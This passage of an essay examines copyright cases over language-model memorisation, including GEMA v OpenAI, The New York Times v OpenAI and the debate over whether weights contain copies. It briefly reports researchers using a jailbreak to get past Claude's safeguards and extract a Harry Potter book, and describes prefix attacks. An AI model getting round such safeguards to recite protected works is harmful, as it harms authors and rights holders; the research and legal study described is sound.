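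Judge Alsup's description of the filters was also limited to the evidence in the case. Within about three months of the ruling, Ahmed and colleagues had extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Anthropic's safeguards did not block every long recitation. But the researchers needed a jailbreak, and the book was not one of those in the lawsuit. A court would still have to decide whether text obtained that way amounts to the "different case" he had in mind.

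### *GEMA v. OpenAI*: simple prompts and nine songs

On 11 November 2025, a court in Munich found OpenAI liable for its models' outputs and for what the models contained. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. The models were ChatGPT 4 and 4o, according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law.

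GEMA's evidence came from simple prompts, not a jailbreak. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the prompts asked for the lyrics or the refrain of a song by its title, and both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. The court concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the model's output to match them by coincidence. It also rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify the specific data in the model that corresponded to each song.

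A court can establish memorisation by comparing the original work with the output of a simple prompt, according to the headnotes to LG München I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) in the official Bavarian database. The headnotes also classify this memorisation as reproduction under German law, because the model holds the work in a physical form that allows it to be perceived indirectly.

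The prompts named the songs without quoting the lyrics, so the words had to come from the model. The simplicity of the prompts also made it harder to blame the user. OpenAI had argued that users produce the outputs through their prompts, but the court held that simple prompts do not transfer liability to users (Thyagarajan, *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*). Both conclusions would have been harder to reach if GEMA had needed thousands of attempts or had pasted in half of each song.

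OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis. The court held that the exception did not cover memorised lyrics. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA largely won its claims for an injunction, information and damages. The court dismissed the claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

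The judgment is not final, because OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025. Lemley and Cooper (2026) described the case as still under appeal. Preiss and Hersey (2025), writing for the legal news service MLex, expected the appeal to centre on whether memorisation is reproduction. MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, expects that the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union.

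German scholars disagree about the finding too. Förster (2026), a law professor, cites Hofmann, who finds it convincing at its core, and Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. Peukert's objection has some force for parameters in general, since nobody can identify which ones store a given song, but it is weaker for a song that the model recites whenever someone asks for it by name.

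### *The New York Times v. OpenAI*: the "manipulated prompts" defence

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. An exhibit to its complaint contained 100 examples in which GPT-4 recited long passages from the newspaper's articles, generally when prompted with the beginning of the article. This technique, called a prefix attack, gives the model far more help than prompting it with a song title does. Among other remedies, the newspaper asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its work.

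OpenAI replied in a blog post, *OpenAI and Journalism* (January 2024), that the newspaper seemed to have manipulated its prompts, often by including long excerpts from the articles. It also suggested that the newspaper had either told the model to recite the articles or picked its examples from many attempts. OpenAI called such recitation a rare bug that it was working to eliminate. In a court filing the next month, it said the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get its examples.

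This defence is much stronger as an argument about ordinary use than about memorisation. Suppose that 30,000 attempts produced the 100 examples. The success rate would be one in 300, and few readers would persist that long to avoid paying for an article. But chance would not produce hundreds of consecutive words of a particular article even once in 300 million attempts. A long excerpt in the prompt may determine whether the model continues the article or writes something else, but it can't supply the wording of the part that follows.

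The objection that the examples were selected is stronger against any estimate of how much of the newspaper GPT-4 had memorised, because the retrained GPT-4 described earlier did worse on randomly chosen articles than on those named in the lawsuit.

In 2025, the federal court in New York refused to dismiss the claim that the models' outputs were substantially similar to the newspaper's articles, as Lemley and Cooper note. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not settle whether the prompts were fair tests. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

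### Do the weights contain a copy?

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest scholarly case against inferring from an extraction attack that a model contains a copy. It argues that a PDF counts as a copy of a book because standard software reproduces the book exactly for anyone who opens the file. An extraction attack is unreliable and usually depends on prior knowledge, since the attacker often supplies part of the work and knows what to look for in the reply.

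They offer several comparisons. An encrypted file that nobody has the key to contains the same information as the readable version, but arguably isn't a copy. An expert may be able to reconstruct a deleted file from a hard drive, but that doesn't mean the drive still stores it in the ordinary sense. Researchers have reconstructed pictures from brain scans of people looking at them, but nobody would say that those people's brains contain copies of the pictures.

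Haviv and colleagues also emphasise the role of the user. In a US case about a remote video recorder, an appeals court held that the subscribers made the copies because they chose which programmes to record, and the company's system only carried out their instructions. By analogy, a person who works hard to extract a novel from a model may be the one who copies it.

Lemley and Cooper reply that prompts and prior knowledge affect when memorised text becomes visible, not whether training put it in the weights. A properly checked extraction test rules out the prompt as the source of the text. They also reject the comparison with brain scans, because there a separate system turns the signal into a picture and fills in what is missing, whereas in book extraction the model under study produces the words itself.

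Their best example is the near-exact copy of the first Harry Potter book that Llama 3.1 70B produced from a snippet of its opening. By simple measures of wording, the generated book was a 99.2% match to the original, and the prompt can't have contained the rest of it. Even a 50-token passage that appears only once in 1,000 attempts is strong evidence. For passages from comparable books that the model had never seen, they cite probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. Compared with the highest of these, a probability of one in 1,000 is greater by a factor of

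10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁶ = 10¹³

or ten trillion.

This settles the technical point, but it partly answers a stronger claim than Haviv and colleagues make. They accept that a trained model encodes information about its training data, and say that attacks reveal data "from which an infringing copy might be extracted". They deny that this makes the model a copy in the legal sense, and measuring probabilities cannot decide that question.

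Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it with relatively little effort. Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book but not of *Sandman Slim*. If a work takes thousands of attempts to extract, courts would probably not find that the model contains a copy, even though the model has memorised the work in the technical sense.

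They defend this by considering the failed attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 produces a passage from the book, the other 999 produce different texts, which nobody thinks the model stored in advance, so it seems odd to say that it stored the one that happens to match. They acknowledge a counterargument, which is that the matching passage may have a probability of one in 1,000 and each of the others one in 100 million. In that case, the model clearly does treat the passage differently.

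The effort required depends on the method as well as the model, which creates a more practical difficulty. In that example, ordinary random sampling produces the passage about once in 1,000 attempts. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, may produce it every time. If a new search method made a book easy to extract, the same weights could go from not containing a copy to containing one. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that the answer will change as research progresses and call this result unsatisfying.

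Courts have not settled the matter either. In November 2025, the same month as the Munich ruling, the English High Court held in a case brought by Getty Images that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs in its training data. The two rulings do not conflict directly, because the cases involved different kinds of models and different evidence. According to Haviv and colleagues, Getty had recovered its trademark with prompts that imitated the exact grammar and structure of its captions. Lemley and Cooper say US courts have not yet addressed the question.

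Even if weights contain a copy, the developer may not be liable. Lemley and Cooper suggest that judges could treat a copy nobody can practically access as too trivial to count, though this would extend current law. They suggest judges could also find the copy to be fair use for the same reasons as training. They prefer a rule based on whether a model produces infringing output. Haviv and colleagues want much the same rule but think current law already supports it. Neither group is wholly disinterested. Lemley has represented the defendants in *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, though he had no clients as of July 2026, and he and Cooper both helped carry out the extraction research they defend.

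A rule based on outputs would still need better measures than counts of matching words. Haviv and colleagues point out that US law gives a factual news article "thin" protection, mainly against near-verbatim copying, but protects a novel's characters and plot as well as its wording. A model can recite a memorised phone number without infringing anyone's copyright. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* kept the characters but almost none of the wording, and it might still raise a copyright question in court.

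One proposal is to ask whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across varied prompts, and whether it would arise without access to the original. The last question serves the same purpose as a matched comparison. The question about varied prompts comes closest to measuring ordinary behaviour, although an attacker could use varied prompts that are all unusual.

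### From nine songs to a rate

A judgment can establish that a particular model recited a particular work in response to the prompts in evidence. The Munich court's finding about the nine songs is good evidence of such recitation, because the prompts were simple and the texts long. But GEMA chose which songs to sue over, and well-known lyrics probably appear on many websites, so the finding doesn't show whether the models had memorised thousands of songs or only a few dozen. It also concerns two models that OpenAI has long since replaced.

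Defeats are even harder to generalise from. The plaintiffs lost in *Kadrey* partly because their expert recovered so little text, and a better extraction method or a different book might have changed the evidence. In *Bartz*, the plaintiffs made no claim about outputs, so the judge had no reason to measure how often Claude recited anything. A count of wins and losses would mostly reflect what the plaintiffs argued and how well they tested the models.

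The New York Times case could produce evidence about ordinary users. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The newspaper's exhibit, by contrast, came from people trying to build a case.

If a search of a random sample of that size found no recited articles, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be about

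3 / 20,000,000 = 0.00000015

or one conversation in 6.7 million. A billion conversations could still include up to about 150 recitations. The estimate would apply only to one newspaper's articles and to the versions of ChatGPT in use at the time. It would, however, include readers who pasted in the opening of an article to get past the paywall. OpenAI called such prompts manipulated when the newspaper used them, but if many subscribers and non-subscribers do the same, they are part of ordinary use.
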